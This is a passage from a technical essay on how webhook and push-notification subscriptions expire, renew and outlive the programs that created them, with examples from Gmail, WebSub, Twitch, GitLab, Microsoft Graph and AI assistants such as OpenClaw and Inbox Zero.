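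The lease's usable length, t_c, is slightly less than the term the server grants, t_s, because the lease takes time to reach the workstation and the two machines' clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time a message spends on the network, the time the two machines take to process it, and an allowance for clock error. If the result is negative, t_c is zero and the lease is useless.

Realistic numbers come from file traffic recorded on a research system called V while it recompiled its own file server. The workstation made 0.864 reads per second. With a lease term of zero, it has to check every read with the server, which takes 1.73 messages per second. With a ten-second lease, that rate is divided by 1 + R t_c, or about 9.6, and falls to 0.18 messages per second, about 10% of the earlier level. These messages had made up 30% of the server's traffic, so its total traffic fell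 by 27%. A simulation based on the recorded traffic closely matched the formula, but showed a slightly greater benefit from short leases because real programs read files in bursts.

Leases longer than ten seconds save few additional messages. By the same formula, a 30-second lease would cut messages to about 4% of the original level but triple the longest wait after a crash. Gray and Cheriton concluded that ten seconds was a good choice for this kind of work.

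For subscriptions, the calculation is simpler because most renewers run on a schedule. If N subscriptions each renew once every r seconds, the platform handles 2N/r messages per second, however often the data changes. A million subscriptions that renew daily produce about 23 messages per second. With a one-hour lifetime and renewal every 30 minutes, they would produce about 1,100. Shorter lifetimes therefore mean more traffic for the platform and more requests for developers to send.

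### Where the comparison breaks down

Gray and Cheriton's leases last for seconds, whereas most of the subscriptions described so far can last for days. One likely reason is that nobody can change a file until a dead workstation's lease on it runs out. A dead program's subscription doesn't delay anyone, though it takes up a little storage, may count towards a limit, and causes some useless deliveries. The platform can tolerate that for a week, even if the accountant would prefer the subscription to end the day she shut her program down.

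Use also extends the leases in the formula, because a workstation renews its lease when someone reads the file. If everyone goes home, the renewals stop and the leases run out, even though the workstation is still switched on. A Gmail renewal job, by contrast, sends its request every day whether or not any code reads the notifications. Gray and Cheriton also considered renewing file leases in advance, which saves users a short delay, but they warned that an idle workstation would keep renewing leases on files that nobody was reading.

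Subscriptions are safer than file leases when a clock is wrong. A file lease depends on both the server's clock and the workstation's, and if the server's runs fast, it may allow a change while the workstation still treats its old copy as current. The platform both keeps a subscription's expiry date and sends the notifications, so a faulty clock on the accountant's computer could make her program renew too late, but it couldn't make Gmail send notifications after the watch had expired.

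Gray and Cheriton's guarantee for leases covers crashes, lost messages and broken networks. It excludes certain *Byzantine* failures, in which a machine keeps running but behaves wrongly, for example by sending false information. A lease therefore deals well with a holder that crashes, but doesn't protect against one that keeps renewing when its owner wants it to stop.

Suppose the accountant has forgotten about a renewal job on a cloud server. Its requests are correct, on time and backed by valid permission, so to the platform it looks like any healthy client. The lease is between the platform and the job, and no message between them conveys the accountant's wish for the subscription to end.

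The party that grants a lease can refuse to extend it. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server stops granting new leases on a file while a change is waiting, so renewals can't block the change forever. For widely shared system files, they proposed that the server itself extend everyone's leases at regular intervals, leaving out any file that was about to change. A platform could also refuse to renew a subscription, but only after someone told it to.

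### From permanent to expiring subscriptions on the web

Web developers tried permanent subscriptions before they settled on leases, which expire. *PubSubHubbub Core 0.3* (Fitzpatrick, Slatkin and Atkins, 2010) described a way to notify programs of new posts on blogs and other feeds. A server called a *hub* kept the list of subscribers and sent each of them the new posts. A subscription was permanent unless the subscriber requested a specific length.

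The hub still had a way to remove dead subscribers. From time to time, it had to send the receiver a test message to ask whether it still wanted the feed. If the receiver kept returning errors, the hub had to delete the subscription. Fitzpatrick and colleagues wanted to keep things simple for subscribers while still allowing "garbage collectable subscriptions for hub hygiene". (Garbage collection is the automatic removal of things that a computer no longer needs.)

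Perepelitsa, writing for Google's PubSubHubbub team, announced that version 0.4 removed both permanent subscriptions and renewals started by the hub. *PubSubHubbub Core 0.4* (Fitzpatrick, Slatkin and colleagues, 2014) required the subscriber to repeat its request before the lease ran out.

Genestoux (2013), one of the editors, explained on the project's mailing list, in *hub renewal best practice?*, that "subscriptions belong to subscribers", who should therefore maintain them. A hub could easily track expiry dates and prompt subscribers to renew. But this was burdensome for "dead" feeds, which still have subscribers though they no longer publish anything.

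Genestoux's argument is about who should bear the burden, but his own company, Superfeedr, made an exception for paying customers. It ran a commercial hub, and its policy was never to explicitly expire their subscriptions.

Perepelitsa was answering a user called DCreemer, who had tens of thousands of subscriptions on various hubs and had relied on the hubs to start the renewals. In February 2013, most of those on Google's hub stopped sending updates. Perepelitsa said in the thread that Google was introducing a new version of its hub, which handled expiry correctly. A month later he added that a subscription lasted ten days, or less if the subscriber asked for less.

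Permanent subscriptions caused problems for subscribers too. Alvefur (2016), in *mod_pubsub_hub/README.markdown*, recorded a change that made an add-on for the chat server Prosody request one-day leases. Years after testing the add-on, Alvefur was still subscribed to a site running GNU Social, a social networking program. This is similar to the accountant's problem, except that Alvefur found the leftover subscription and could prevent the next one.

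### What WebSub requires

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, now publishes the protocol under the name WebSub. The current version, *WebSub* (Genestoux, 2026), includes a June 2026 update that added protections against malicious scripts. Under the specification, hubs must enforce expiry and "MUST NOT issue perpetual lease durations". The hub chooses the lease length and may ignore the subscriber's preference. The security section recommends short leases, with ten days as "a good default".

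WebSub compares the expiry times to DHCP leases, through which a router lends each device a network address for a limited time. If a guest's phone leaves the house without giving up its address, the router can lend the address to another device once the lease ends. The sentence that makes this comparison still describes expiry as the hub's decision because its wording comes from the 2010 draft, when that was true.

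A WebSub renewal also tests the receiver. When a subscriber asks to renew, the hub sends a random string to the receiver's address, and the receiver must return it. If the receiver is down, or answers "404" to reject the subscription, the renewal fails and the subscription keeps its old expiry date.

This makes a forgotten renewal job less of a problem. Suppose the accountant subscribed to a supplier's price list through a WebSub hub, then shut down her receiver but left the renewal job running. The job would keep sending requests, but each would fail the test, and the lease would run out. With Gmail, the renewals would probably still succeed.

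Failed deliveries don't end a WebSub subscription. The hub may give up on an individual notification, but it must keep the subscription active until the lease ends and try again whenever the feed updates. A receiver can answer a delivery with the code "410", which permits the hub to end the subscription early. The subscriber can also ask to unsubscribe, and the hub may withdraw a subscription at any time.

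### Why Airtable and Jira set an expiry date

Airtable, an online database service, makes webhooks expire after seven days to "help you clean up your unused webhooks", according to its *Webhooks overview*. A program can extend a webhook for another seven days by sending a refresh request or by fetching the list of changes, so ordinary use can renew it.

Airtable webhooks that developers created with an older kind of key never expire, and some customers on its Enterprise plan can still use them. But nobody can create new ones, so they should gradually disappear.

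Jira, Atlassian's software for tracking projects and tasks, has a longer limit of 30 days from when an app creates or refreshes the webhook. Atlassian's *Webhooks* guide says this is to avoid "sending webhooks no one listens to anymore". Both companies set expiry to reduce waste, and neither presents it as a way to switch anything off. For reducing waste, it hardly matters whether an unused webhook ends today or in three weeks.

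The 30-day limit applies only to webhooks that apps register through one part of Jira's API. An administrator can also create a webhook on Jira's settings page or with a different API request. Atlassian explains how to delete these "admin webhooks" but mentions no expiry date for them.

Atlassian doesn't explain why it treats the two kinds differently, but who can manage them may be part of the reason. The admin webhooks belong to the whole Jira site, and a single request lists them all. According to Atlassian's reference for the interface that apps use, an app can list and delete only the webhooks it registered. If the app is gone, nobody else can use those requests to find or remove its webhooks, but nobody needs to if the webhooks expire on their own.

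An abandoned admin webhook, by contrast, appears to stay until someone deletes it. Jira retries each failed delivery up to five times. After 30 minutes without a successful delivery, it attempts each notification only once until one gets through, which reduces wasted traffic but doesn't remove the webhook.

### Why Twitch stopped making subscriptions expire

Outside programs use notifications from Twitch, the live-streaming site, to learn, for example, that a broadcaster has gone live or gained a follower. Twitch's original webhooks followed the WebSub standard. In a forum thread titled *Subscription rules confuse me*, a developer quoting Twitch's guide gave the maximum subscription lifetime as ten days, after which the program had to request the subscription again.

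Twitch then built a replacement called EventSub. In *Deprecation of WebSub-based Webhooks*, Conover (2021) announced in June that Twitch would close the old system that September. Conover listed "no longer requiring resubscribing to topics" among the improvements. When subscriptions expire, a program that follows thousands of broadcasters has to track thousands of expiry dates and renew each subscription on time, or it misses events. Conover treated renewal purely as a burden and didn't discuss abandoned subscriptions.

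WebSub forbids perpetual leases, so Twitch had to stop following the standard to let subscriptions run without expiring. According to a reply in another forum thread, *Webhook lease_seconds not consistent*, a program stays subscribed after the change until it cancels or loses its authorization.

Twitch's webhook subscriptions don't expire, but Twitch may revoke them at any time, according to its *Getting Events Using Webhook Callbacks*. Reasons include the receiver failing too often to reply within a few seconds, a user withdrawing permission or leaving Twitch, and Twitch retiring the version of the event that the program subscribed to.

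Twitch's *Managing Subscriptions* warns developers to delete all subscriptions before they delete an application, because otherwise Twitch will keep sending notifications to the registered addresses. If the accountant's program used Twitch, and she deleted its registration while the cloud server was still accepting notifications, the notifications could continue indefinitely, whereas under the old system they would have ended within ten days.

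Twitch also offers streaming over a WebSocket, a connection that ends when the program stops. If the program closes the connection or doesn't answer one of Twitch's regular "ping" messages, Twitch disables the subscriptions that use it. The pings work like a very short lease that the program renews by answering.

### Removing subscriptions after failed deliveries

Shopify, which hosts online shops, and GitLab, which hosts software projects, also let webhooks run without an expiration date. Like Twitch, they check for receivers that have stopped working.

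Delivery failures alone don't show whether a receiver has been abandoned or is temporarily down. Shopify's *Troubleshoot webhooks* says that Shopify stops trying to deliver a notification after eight failed attempts. A reply on its developer forum, in *Webhooks retry after an error*, adds that eight consecutive failures delete the subscription if an app created it through Shopify's Admin interface. The developer who asked was using Amazon's cloud service to receive notifications, and the reply confirmed that an outage there could delete subscriptions the app still needed.

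GitLab disables a failing webhook but keeps its record. In version 16.11, it did this after four consecutive failures. If the receiver had timed out or returned a server error, GitLab disabled the webhook for a minute, then for longer after each further failure, up to 24 hours. If the receiver had rejected the request as invalid, the webhook stayed disabled until someone turned it back on.

In November 2024, GitLab (2024) announced that all webhooks would be able to recover by themselves, whatever the error. There still seems to be a limit. According to Wilson's *How to Solve GitLab's Automatic Webhook Disabling*, a guide from the webhook company Hookdeck, GitLab disables a webhook temporarily after four failures and permanently after 40.

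In version 16.11, GitLab offered this protection on its public site but not on GitLab Dedicated, which runs a separate copy of GitLab for each customer. Organizations that ran GitLab on their own servers had to turn the protection on. Without it, a webhook could apparently keep failing forever.

Counting failed deliveries also misses dead receivers whose subscriptions watch data that never changes. The platform sends them nothing, so no delivery can fail. The "dead" feeds that Genestoux complained about are an example.

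A receiver may also accept notifications that nobody wants. In *jdev*, a chat among developers of the messaging protocol XMPP, debacle and singpolyma (2026) discussed subscriptions left behind by deleted accounts and by web clients whose addresses change at each login. Singpolyma thought that a service could disable a subscription after months of failed deliveries. But the web clients' subscriptions might produce no errors, only messages that the other side silently ignored forever.

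Expiry dates and failure counts therefore test different things. An expiry date tests whether something is still renewing the subscription, while a failure count tests whether something is still accepting the notifications. Suppose the accountant's office program creates the subscription and renews it if necessary, while her cloud server receives the notifications:

| Still running | If the platform uses expiry dates | If the platform counts failures |
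|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ends on the expiry date | Ends after enough failures, if the data changes |
| Only the cloud server | Ends on the expiry date | Continues |
| Only the office program | Usually continues, though WebSub would refuse the renewal | Ends after enough failures, if the data changes |
| Both | Continues | Continues |

If the accountant shuts down the office program but forgets about the cloud server, only an expiry date will stop the notifications. The server accepts every one, so a platform that counts failures will keep sending them. A failure count is more useful if she shuts down the server but leaves the office program running.

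A platform can use both tests, as Airtable does. When a notification fails, Airtable retries it for about a day, then turns off notifications for that webhook until a program turns them back on. It keeps recording changes in the meantime so that the program can catch up later. Separately, a webhook expires after seven days if nothing refreshes it or fetches its changes, even if its receiver still answers.

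## How long do notifications continue after renewal stops?

When the renewal program stops, notifications can continue for the subscription's full lifetime minus the time since the last successful renewal. For a seven-day Gmail watch renewed daily, this is six to seven days. Renewing more often makes this period slightly longer on average, because the last renewal is more recent when the program stops.

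### The residual-time formula

Suppose each renewal moves the expiry date to a time L after the request, and the renewer sends one request every r. If the renewer stops when a time s has passed since its last renewal, then:

**residual time = L − s**

The renewer would have sent its next request at r, so s is between zero and r. The residual time ranges from L, if the renewer stops right after a renewal, down to L − r, if it stops just before the next one. If the renewer is equally likely to stop at any point in the interval, s averages r/2 and the residual time averages L − r/2.

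For the accountant's Gmail watch, L is 168 hours and r is 24 hours, so the residual time is between 144 and 168 hours and averages 156. In the earlier timeline, she shut the program down six hours after a renewal, which left 162 hours.

People don't usually shut programs down at random times. If the program renews at 09:00 and the accountant always closes it at 17:00, s is always eight hours and the residual time is always 160 hours.

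The range also holds only if the latest renewal succeeded. If the last two attempts before she shut the program down had failed, s would be between 48 and 72 hours, and notifications would continue for another 96 to 120 hours.

The formula is useful for planning, when the developer is choosing L and r and doesn't know when the program will stop. A developer who can look up a subscription's expiry date doesn't need the formula.

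On Microsoft Graph, the formula gives the time until the record expires. Notifications may stop sooner because Graph also needs a valid access token for the subscription.

### OpenClaw's Gmail watch

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant. Its Gateway process runs in the background, renews its own Gmail watch, connects the assistant to chat services and other tools, and can start the assistant when an email arrives.

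OpenClaw receives Gmail notifications through gog, an open-source command-line program for Google services. One gog command registers the watch, and another runs the receiver. When Pub/Sub delivers a notification, the receiver fetches the new email from Gmail and passes it to the Gateway, which starts the assistant.

OpenClaw's command reference gives a default renewal interval of 720 minutes (12 hours). With L at 168 hours and r at 12, notifications continue for 156 to 168 hours after the Gateway stops, with an average of 162 hours (6.75 days).

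The Gateway counts the 12 hours from when it starts, so on a laptop where it runs only from nine to five, the renewal timer never goes off. The watch still doesn't expire, because the Gateway registers it again at startup each morning, which leaves 160 hours on the watch each evening.

A March 2026 copy of the source code, OpenClaw's *Gmail Watcher Service*, contains the routine that stops all this:

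1. It sets a flag that prevents any further renewals or restarts.
2. It cancels the renewal timer.
3. It asks the receiver, which is a separate process on the same computer, to exit.
4. If the receiver is still running after three seconds, it kills the receiver by force.
5. It writes "gmail watcher stopped" to the log.

None of these steps contacts Google. The log message is accurate about the processes on the user's computer, but a user could easily take it to mean that the watch has ended too. The stop routine in an early version of the code, from when the project was called Clawdis, doesn't contact Google either. The Gateway in that version runs the routine whenever it shuts down, so even a normal shutdown leaves the watch in place.

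According to gog's *Gmail watch*, the command "gog gmail watch stop" ends the watch by calling Gmail's stop method and also clears gog's local record. The March stop routine doesn't use this command, but a user can run it by hand.

OpenClaw may have changed its code since March, but the Gateway probably still leaves the watch behind. According to OpenClaw's command reference as of November 2026, when a user interrupts "gmail run", which runs the receiver and the renewals without the Gateway, OpenClaw cancels any renewal work and shuts down the related processes. The reference doesn't mention a request to Google, although it could omit a step that the code performs. The July edition describes "gmail run" as the same logic that the Gateway uses.

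The November wording suggests one improvement. In the March code, cancelling the timer doesn't interrupt a renewal already in progress, and OpenClaw allows each attempt up to two minutes. A renewal could therefore succeed just after the user stopped the Gateway, and the watch would last another week.

Restarting the Gateway registers the watch again. If a user stops OpenClaw on Monday and opens it for five minutes on Thursday to check a setting, the watch lasts until the following Thursday. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes a setting that prevents this by telling the Gateway not to start the Gmail watcher. OpenClaw's setup wizard also starts a watch, so someone who completes the setup and never uses the program again leaves a watch running for seven days.

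A user who wants to know exactly when the watch will lapse can ask gog, which saves the expiry time in a file on the computer. The file remains after the Gateway stops. (The gog command that registers a watch also accepts a time limit, but Gmail's request has no field for one. A shorter limit probably changes only gog's own record, and Gmail would keep sending notifications for the full week.)

### Why does frequent renewal lengthen the residual time?

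Each renewal resets the lifetime, so a program that renews often nearly always has close to a full lifetime left when it stops. The table shows this for a seven-day subscription:

| Renewal interval | Residual time | Average | Failed renewals it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 24 to 168 hours | 96 hours | 0 |
| 24 hours | 144 to 168 hours | 156 hours | 5 |
| 12 hours | 156 to 168 hours | 162 hours | 12 |
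| 1 hour | 167 to 168 hours | 167.5 hours | 166 |

Developers renew subscriptions frequently to protect against outages. If a subscription lasts 168 hours and the renewer runs daily, it has six attempts after each successful renewal, the last at 144 hours. A seventh would fall at 168 hours, exactly when the subscription expires, which is too late to rely on. The subscription survives as long as one of the six attempts succeeds.

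If a subscription lasts for time L and the system tries to renew it every r, the number of attempts before expiry is L/r, rounded up to a whole number, minus one. All but one of those attempts can fail without the subscription expiring.

Counting renewal attempts can overstate how safe a subscription is, because failures often have a common cause. If the accountant's internet connection is down, every attempt fails until it comes back. If an outage begins just before the 24-hour attempt, it must end before the 144-hour attempt for the subscription to be renewed in time. Daily renewal is therefore certain to survive any outage shorter than 120 hours, and may survive a longer one, depending on when it starts. With OpenClaw's 12-hour interval, renewal is certain to survive any outage shorter than 144 hours.

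Some faults don't clear up by themselves. OpenClaw users typically create their own project in Google Cloud to give gog access to Gmail. If they leave the project in "testing" status, the credential that gog uses to obtain new access tokens can expire after seven days, according to gog. After that, every renewal fails. In the March code, the Gateway logs each failure and tries again 12 hours later. The 12 spare attempts will fail too, but the user has about a week to notice the errors and authorize gog again before the watch expires.

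A watch that can survive a five-day outage will also survive the first five days after a deliberate shutdown, because Gmail receives no renewals in either case. For any choice of L and r, notifications continue after a shutdown for longer than the longest outage that the schedule is certain to survive. A developer who wants notifications to end within an hour of a shutdown must accept that an hour-long outage may end them too.

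Only a shorter subscription lifetime reduces the maximum residual time. Renewing less often isn't a good alternative, because a six-day interval lowers the average to 96 hours but leaves the maximum at 168, and a single failed renewal then ends the subscription.

The 25-hour Drive channel suggested earlier, which the program replaces every 24 hours, has the same weakness. Its residual time is short, ranging from 1 to 25 hours and averaging 13. But the program has only one scheduled attempt to replace the channel before it expires, so a single failure lets it expire. Replacing the channel every 12 hours would allow one failure and raise the average residual time to 19 hours.

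### What a 45-minute lifetime costs

The shortest subscription lifetime Microsoft Graph allows is 45 minutes. If the accountant's program requests 45 minutes each time and renews every 20 minutes, the subscription will expire 25 to 45 minutes after the program stops, or 35 minutes on average.

The program tries to renew the subscription twice before it expires, at 20 and 40 minutes, so the subscription can survive one failed attempt. It is certain to survive only outages shorter than 20 minutes. A slow software update or a laptop that goes to sleep over lunch could end it.

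The other cost is the number of requests. A company that watches 1,000 mailboxes and renews each one every 20 minutes sends 3,000 renewals an hour. With daily renewal of seven-day subscriptions, it sends about 42. There are choices between these two:

| Lifetime | Renewal interval | Average residual time | Failures it can survive | Renewals per hour for 1,000 mailboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 20 minutes | 35 minutes | 1 | 3,000 |
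| 6 hours | 2.5 hours | 4.75 hours | 1 | 400 |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 20 hours | 1 | 125 |
| 7 days | 24 hours | 6.5 days | 5 | 42 |

To survive k failures, a program has to fit at least k + 1 attempts into each lifetime, so r must be less than L/(k + 1). For N subscriptions, the number of renewals per hour must therefore be greater than:

**N(k + 1) / L**

where L is in hours. If the developer keeps the same number of spare attempts, halving the lifetime doubles the minimum number of requests.

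For most developers, 3,000 requests an hour isn't a large load, because spread evenly it is less than one a second. But if a server restarts and sets 1,000 timers at once, it will send 1,000 requests together every 20 minutes, which the platform is more likely to throttle. Adding a random delay to each timer would spread the requests out.

A program can also survive more failures without renewing more often if it retries a failed request quickly instead of waiting for the next scheduled renewal. If the 45-minute subscription's renewal fails at 20 minutes and the program retries every minute, it gets 25 attempts before expiry instead of two. This protects well against a brief error at Microsoft's end but helps little in longer outages, because the subscription still expires at 45 minutes. The longest outage the program is certain to survive rises only from 20 minutes to 24.

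For a single user, the load hardly matters, since the accountant's program would send 72 renewals a day instead of one. It is harder for her to decide whether a missed email matters more than a day or a week of unwanted notifications. If she watches for invoices due in 30 days, she might accept an occasional gap, provided the program checks for missed messages when it restarts.

### How many notifications does the platform send?

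The number of notifications after a shutdown is roughly the average number of matching changes per hour times the residual time in hours. If the accountant gets 30 emails a day, or 1.25 an hour, 162 hours of residual time produce about 203 notifications. At that rate, the 45-minute Graph subscription produces less than one on average.

The rate should match the days it is applied to. After a shutdown on Wednesday afternoon, the residual time includes a weekend. If nobody emails the accountant on Saturdays or Sundays, the estimate falls from 203 to about 143.

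The count of emails may also be lower than the count of notifications, because deleting a message or changing its labels can trigger a notification. By default, gog's receiver looks only for new messages, so it may receive more notifications than it acts on.

Google allows one notification per second for each mailbox and drops any beyond that, so a mailbox can generate at most 604,800 notifications in seven days, even if faulty code has created a loop.

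### When do these notifications cause any action?

The number of actions depends on how long the receiver and the code that acts on its notifications both keep running during the residual time. Suppose two of the accountant's 30 daily emails contain invoices, and the code that pays them runs on the cloud server. If she shuts down only the office program, the server will pay 13 or 14 more invoices before the watch lapses. If she also stops the server after two days, it will pay only about four.

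After a normal OpenClaw shutdown, no notifications should reach the assistant, because the stop routine has killed the receiver and the Gateway isn't running to start the assistant. In the default setup, Pub/Sub reaches the receiver through Tailscale Funnel, a service that gives a program on a private computer a public web address. The March stop routine leaves that address in place, but nothing behind it can accept a notification.

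If the Gateway crashes, the stop routine never runs, and the receiver may survive as a separate process. It could then accept notifications and fetch emails, but it couldn't pass them to the Gateway. In the version of gog that its guide describes, the receiver logs the failed delivery and moves on to the next change, so the assistant wouldn't see those emails even after the user restarted the Gateway.

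Users can also run the receiver and the Gateway on separate computers. If they run the receiver with "gmail run" and stop only the Gateway, the assistant can't act, but renewal continues, so the residual time doesn't start.

When the user restarts OpenClaw within the week, Pub/Sub can deliver the notifications it has been holding, but they may not produce a burst of late activity. After a notification, gog fetches from Gmail the changes since a saved point in the mailbox's history. Restarting the Gateway registers the watch again, and gog then saves a new starting point. This seems to replace the old one, in which case gog will skip emails that arrived during the shutdown.

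New emails will start the assistant again, however, and the consequences depend on what it is allowed to do. Unless the user chooses otherwise, OpenClaw hands incoming Gmail messages to its default agent, which could respond to an unwanted notification by doing anything the user has permitted, including replying to the sender. OpenClaw recommends a separate agent that can summarize an email but can't browse the web, run commands or change files, so that an unwanted notification produces at most an unwanted summary.

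## What does the renewing, and does it stop when the application stops?

A subscription lapses when its renewer stops, whether or not the application that uses it is still running. If the application renews its own subscription, renewal stops when the application does. If something else renews it, the subscription may continue for years after the owner shuts down the application, deletes it or throws away the computer. A renewer can also fail while the application is still working, and the application then stops getting notifications.

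At least five things can renew a subscription: a timer inside the application, a separate scheduled job, code that responds to reminders from the platform, ordinary use (on some platforms), or an integration company acting for its customers. Anyone who wants the notifications to end has to switch off something different in each case.

### A timer inside the application

In the simplest arrangement, the application starts a timer when it creates the subscription and sends a renewal each time the timer goes off. OpenClaw's Gateway renews its Gmail watch this way. When the process ends, the timer stops, and the subscription then expires.

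To stop the renewals, the user has to end the process that runs the renewal timer. If the accountant closes her program's window but part of the program keeps running in the background, the renewals may continue. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it exits, which restarts the timer.

This arrangement can also lose a subscription that the application still needs. Nylas, a company that sells software for connecting to email accounts, warns developers not to keep Graph subscription IDs only in memory. When a developer installs a new version of the application, the old process exits and the IDs are lost. The new process has a working timer but no ID to put in the renewal request, so the subscription lapses even though, to its users, the application never stopped. A Gmail watch would survive this mistake because it has no ID.

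### A separate scheduled job

Inbox Zero is an open-source AI assistant that organizes email and drafts replies. People can run it on their own servers, and its *Docker/VPS Deployment Guide* describes a setup with several containers, which are isolated programs that start and stop separately. One container runs the web application, and another, called "cron", sends it requests at fixed intervals. Every six hours, one of these requests makes the web application renew its Gmail and Outlook subscriptions.

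Renewal therefore needs both containers. If the owner stops the web application, the cron container's requests fail and no renewal reaches Google or Microsoft. If the owner stops only the cron container, the assistant keeps handling email until the subscriptions run out. For a Gmail watch, that takes 162 to 168 hours, so nobody may notice the mistake for almost a week. Inbox Zero's *Production Operations* warns that the web process alone doesn't run every background task, and tells owners to check watch renewal after each deployment.

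Renewals can resume after a restart. When the cron container starts, it waits for the web application to respond and then immediately sends the first renewal request, according to Inbox Zero's guide. If the owner had stopped only the web application, restarting it would lead to a renewal within six hours.

A scheduled job can also contact the platform directly, without going through the application. skills.sh's *gws-events-renew*, another set of instructions for AI agents, describes a command that renews all Google Workspace event subscriptions expiring within a chosen period, such as one hour or two days, and suggests running it on a schedule. The command has its own access to Google, so it could keep renewing the accountant's subscription after she had deleted the program that created it.

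Because the command can renew subscriptions in bulk, a job someone set up for one subscription could also renew others that an agent created later with the same credentials, even if neither the agent nor its user arranged it. To let those subscriptions lapse, someone would have to find and stop the job.

### Lifecycle notifications

An application can also rely on the platform to signal when to renew. Microsoft Graph and the Google Workspace Events API send *lifecycle notifications*, which are messages about the subscription itself rather than the data it covers.

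On Graph, the application gives an address for these messages when it creates the subscription. This can be the receiver's address or a different one. According to Microsoft's *Reduce missing subscriptions and change notifications*, an application that left it out has to delete the subscription and create a new one to add it. Each message includes the subscription's ID, its expiry date, the secret string and one of three event types:

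| Event | When Graph sends it | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|
| reauthorizationRequired | The access token or the subscription will soon expire, or an administrator has withdrawn permission | Reauthorize or renew the subscription |
| subscriptionRemoved | Graph has removed the subscription, for example because the user has to sign in again | Create a new subscription and fetch any changes it missed |
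| missed | Graph may have failed to deliver some notifications, for example because of throttling | Fetch the data again to find the missing changes |

In October 2024, Graph sent the first event for every kind of resource. It sent subscriptionRemoved only for Teams chat messages and for Outlook messages, events and contacts, and it sent "missed" only for the three Outlook resources.

An application that gets a reauthorizationRequired message should reply "202 Accepted", check that the message is genuine and make sure its own access token is valid. It can then send a "reauthorize" request, which refreshes the subscription's authorization without changing its expiry date, or a PATCH request with a new expiry date, which refreshes the authorization and renews the subscription.

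The developer's choice between these requests determines whether the subscription can run indefinitely. If the code only reauthorizes, notifications continue until the original expiry date and then end. If it answers each reminder with a PATCH request, it can extend the subscription every time. If it does nothing, Graph may deliver notifications for a while but eventually pauses them. Microsoft warns that the application can permanently lose notifications of changes during the pause, and advises it to fetch those changes itself.

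Developers can't count on a particular schedule for these messages. Microsoft's sample code for the timing sends them as often as every 15 minutes when the token is close to expiry, but Microsoft says the frequency may vary from every few minutes to rarely. Because an access token expires much sooner than a seven-day subscription, Graph could send many messages during that week. Code that answered each one with a PATCH request for the maximum duration would keep the expiry date almost seven days away.

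Some developers have received far fewer reminders. Gentles (2023) reported in *How to receive lifecycle notifications for event subscriptions* that the reminder for a one-hour subscription arrived about a minute before it expired. In *Outlook message subscription reveived nothing about lifecycle event "reauthorizationRequired"*, yan (2024) reported receiving "missed" events but no reminder before an Outlook subscription expired. These are individual reports, and yan's own code may have been at fault. But an application that relies entirely on reminders has no fallback if one doesn't arrive, and Microsoft tells developers they still need to renew subscriptions before they expire.

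The Google Workspace Events API sends reminders on a more predictable schedule, one 12 hours before a subscription expires and another an hour before. A four-hour subscription is too short for the first reminder, so the application presumably gets only the second. Google also sends one event when it suspends a subscription because of an error and a different one when a subscription expires.

### How can reminders keep a subscription going without a timer?

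A cloud function is a piece of code that a cloud company runs when an event arrives. Between events, there may be no running process at all. Suppose the accountant's office program creates a seven-day Workspace Events subscription for her receipts folder, and a cloud function handles everything that Google sends to the Pub/Sub topic:

1. Twelve hours before the subscription expires, Google publishes a reminder to the topic.
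2. Pub/Sub delivers the reminder, which starts the function.
3. The function sends Google a PATCH request, and the expiry date moves to seven days after the request.
4. The function finishes.
5. Six and a half days later, Google publishes the next reminder.

Google supplies the timing for this loop, so the accountant doesn't need a timer. The loop doesn't need the office program either. The subscription can continue indefinitely as long as the function has valid credentials. To break the loop, she would have to delete the function, disconnect it from the topic or delete the subscription.

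The long gap between renewals makes the loop easy to miss. Suppose the accountant shuts down the office program a day after a renewal and checks the expiry date every morning. The date stays the same for five and a half days, as if nothing were renewing the subscription. Then, half a day before the subscription is due to expire, the date moves forward by most of a week.

If the function itself stops working, the seven-day subscription has between 12 and 168 hours left, or 90 on average. A four-hour subscription that the function renews an hour before expiry would have one to four hours left, or two and a half on average. With the seven-day subscription, the function also gets a second chance to renew, because Google sends another reminder 11 hours after the first.

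Google uses reminders in a sample application that answers employees' questions in its chat service. According to Google's *Answer questions based on Chat conversations with a Gemini AI Chat app*, the application stores the messages from a chat space and subscribes to new ones. When someone posts a question, it uses Google's Gemini model to find an answer in the earlier messages. The application renews the subscription when a reminder arrives.

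The sample has two cloud functions. The first, "app", responds when someone adds the assistant to a chat space or removes it. The second, "eventsApp", processes the events that arrive through Pub/Sub, so it probably handles the reminders too. If a developer deleted only "app", "eventsApp" could apparently keep answering questions and renewing the subscription.

Deleting "app" would also remove the sample's normal way of ending the subscription. In the 2024 code on GitHub, that function handles chat events and deletes the subscription when someone removes the assistant from the space. Google's tutorial recommends deleting the entire cloud project when finished, which would remove both functions and the topic.

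Other developers have considered the same design. The University of Cambridge's *Add subscription renewal handling* is a task to make an event handler "self-renew" its Graph subscriptions whenever it receives a renewal notification. *How I Built a System to Automatically Sync KB Articles* (2026), by an engineer at the consultancy Classmethod, gives the options of renewing a Workspace Events subscription every six days with a scheduled job or renewing it in response to the reminders. The engineer eventually chose to poll every 15 minutes, partly because polling needed no subscription renewal, but left the event-handling code in place for later use.

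On Graph, lifecycle notifications can have their own address, so the code that answers these reminders can run on a different machine from both the main program and the receiver. The accountant could shut down the office program and the cloud server that handles her email, and a third machine could keep renewing the subscription. This may not work, because Nylas says that Graph tests the receiver again at every renewal, in which case renewals would fail once the server was gone. Microsoft doesn't mention such a test in its instructions for answering reminders.

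### Unique's connectors for AI assistants

Unique, a software company, makes connectors that give AI assistants access to Microsoft Teams and Outlook. Both connectors renew their Graph subscriptions when they receive reauthorizationRequired messages.

The Teams connector can copy the transcripts of a user's meetings into a company's knowledge base. According to Unique's *Teams MCP*, the connector creates a subscription when the user turns this feature on through one of its tools. By default, it sets the subscription to expire at the next 03:00 UTC, when few notifications are likely to arrive. When Graph sends a reminder, the connector moves the expiry to the next 03:00. The assistant isn't involved in the renewal, so closing it shouldn't end the subscription.

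To let the subscription lapse, someone has to stop the connector's server or remove the subscription from its database. If the server stopped at 15:00 UTC, the subscription would end 12 hours later. Unique expects reminders at least 15 minutes before expiry, much more notice than Gentles got.

The connector ignores reminders for any subscription that isn't in its database. When a user turns transcript collection off, the connector deletes its own record first and then sends Graph a request to delete the subscription. If that request fails, Graph may continue to send notifications, but the connector discards them. It also ignores the next reminder, so the subscription lapses within about a day. Code that responded to every reminder without such a check could keep renewing a subscription that its user had tried to end.

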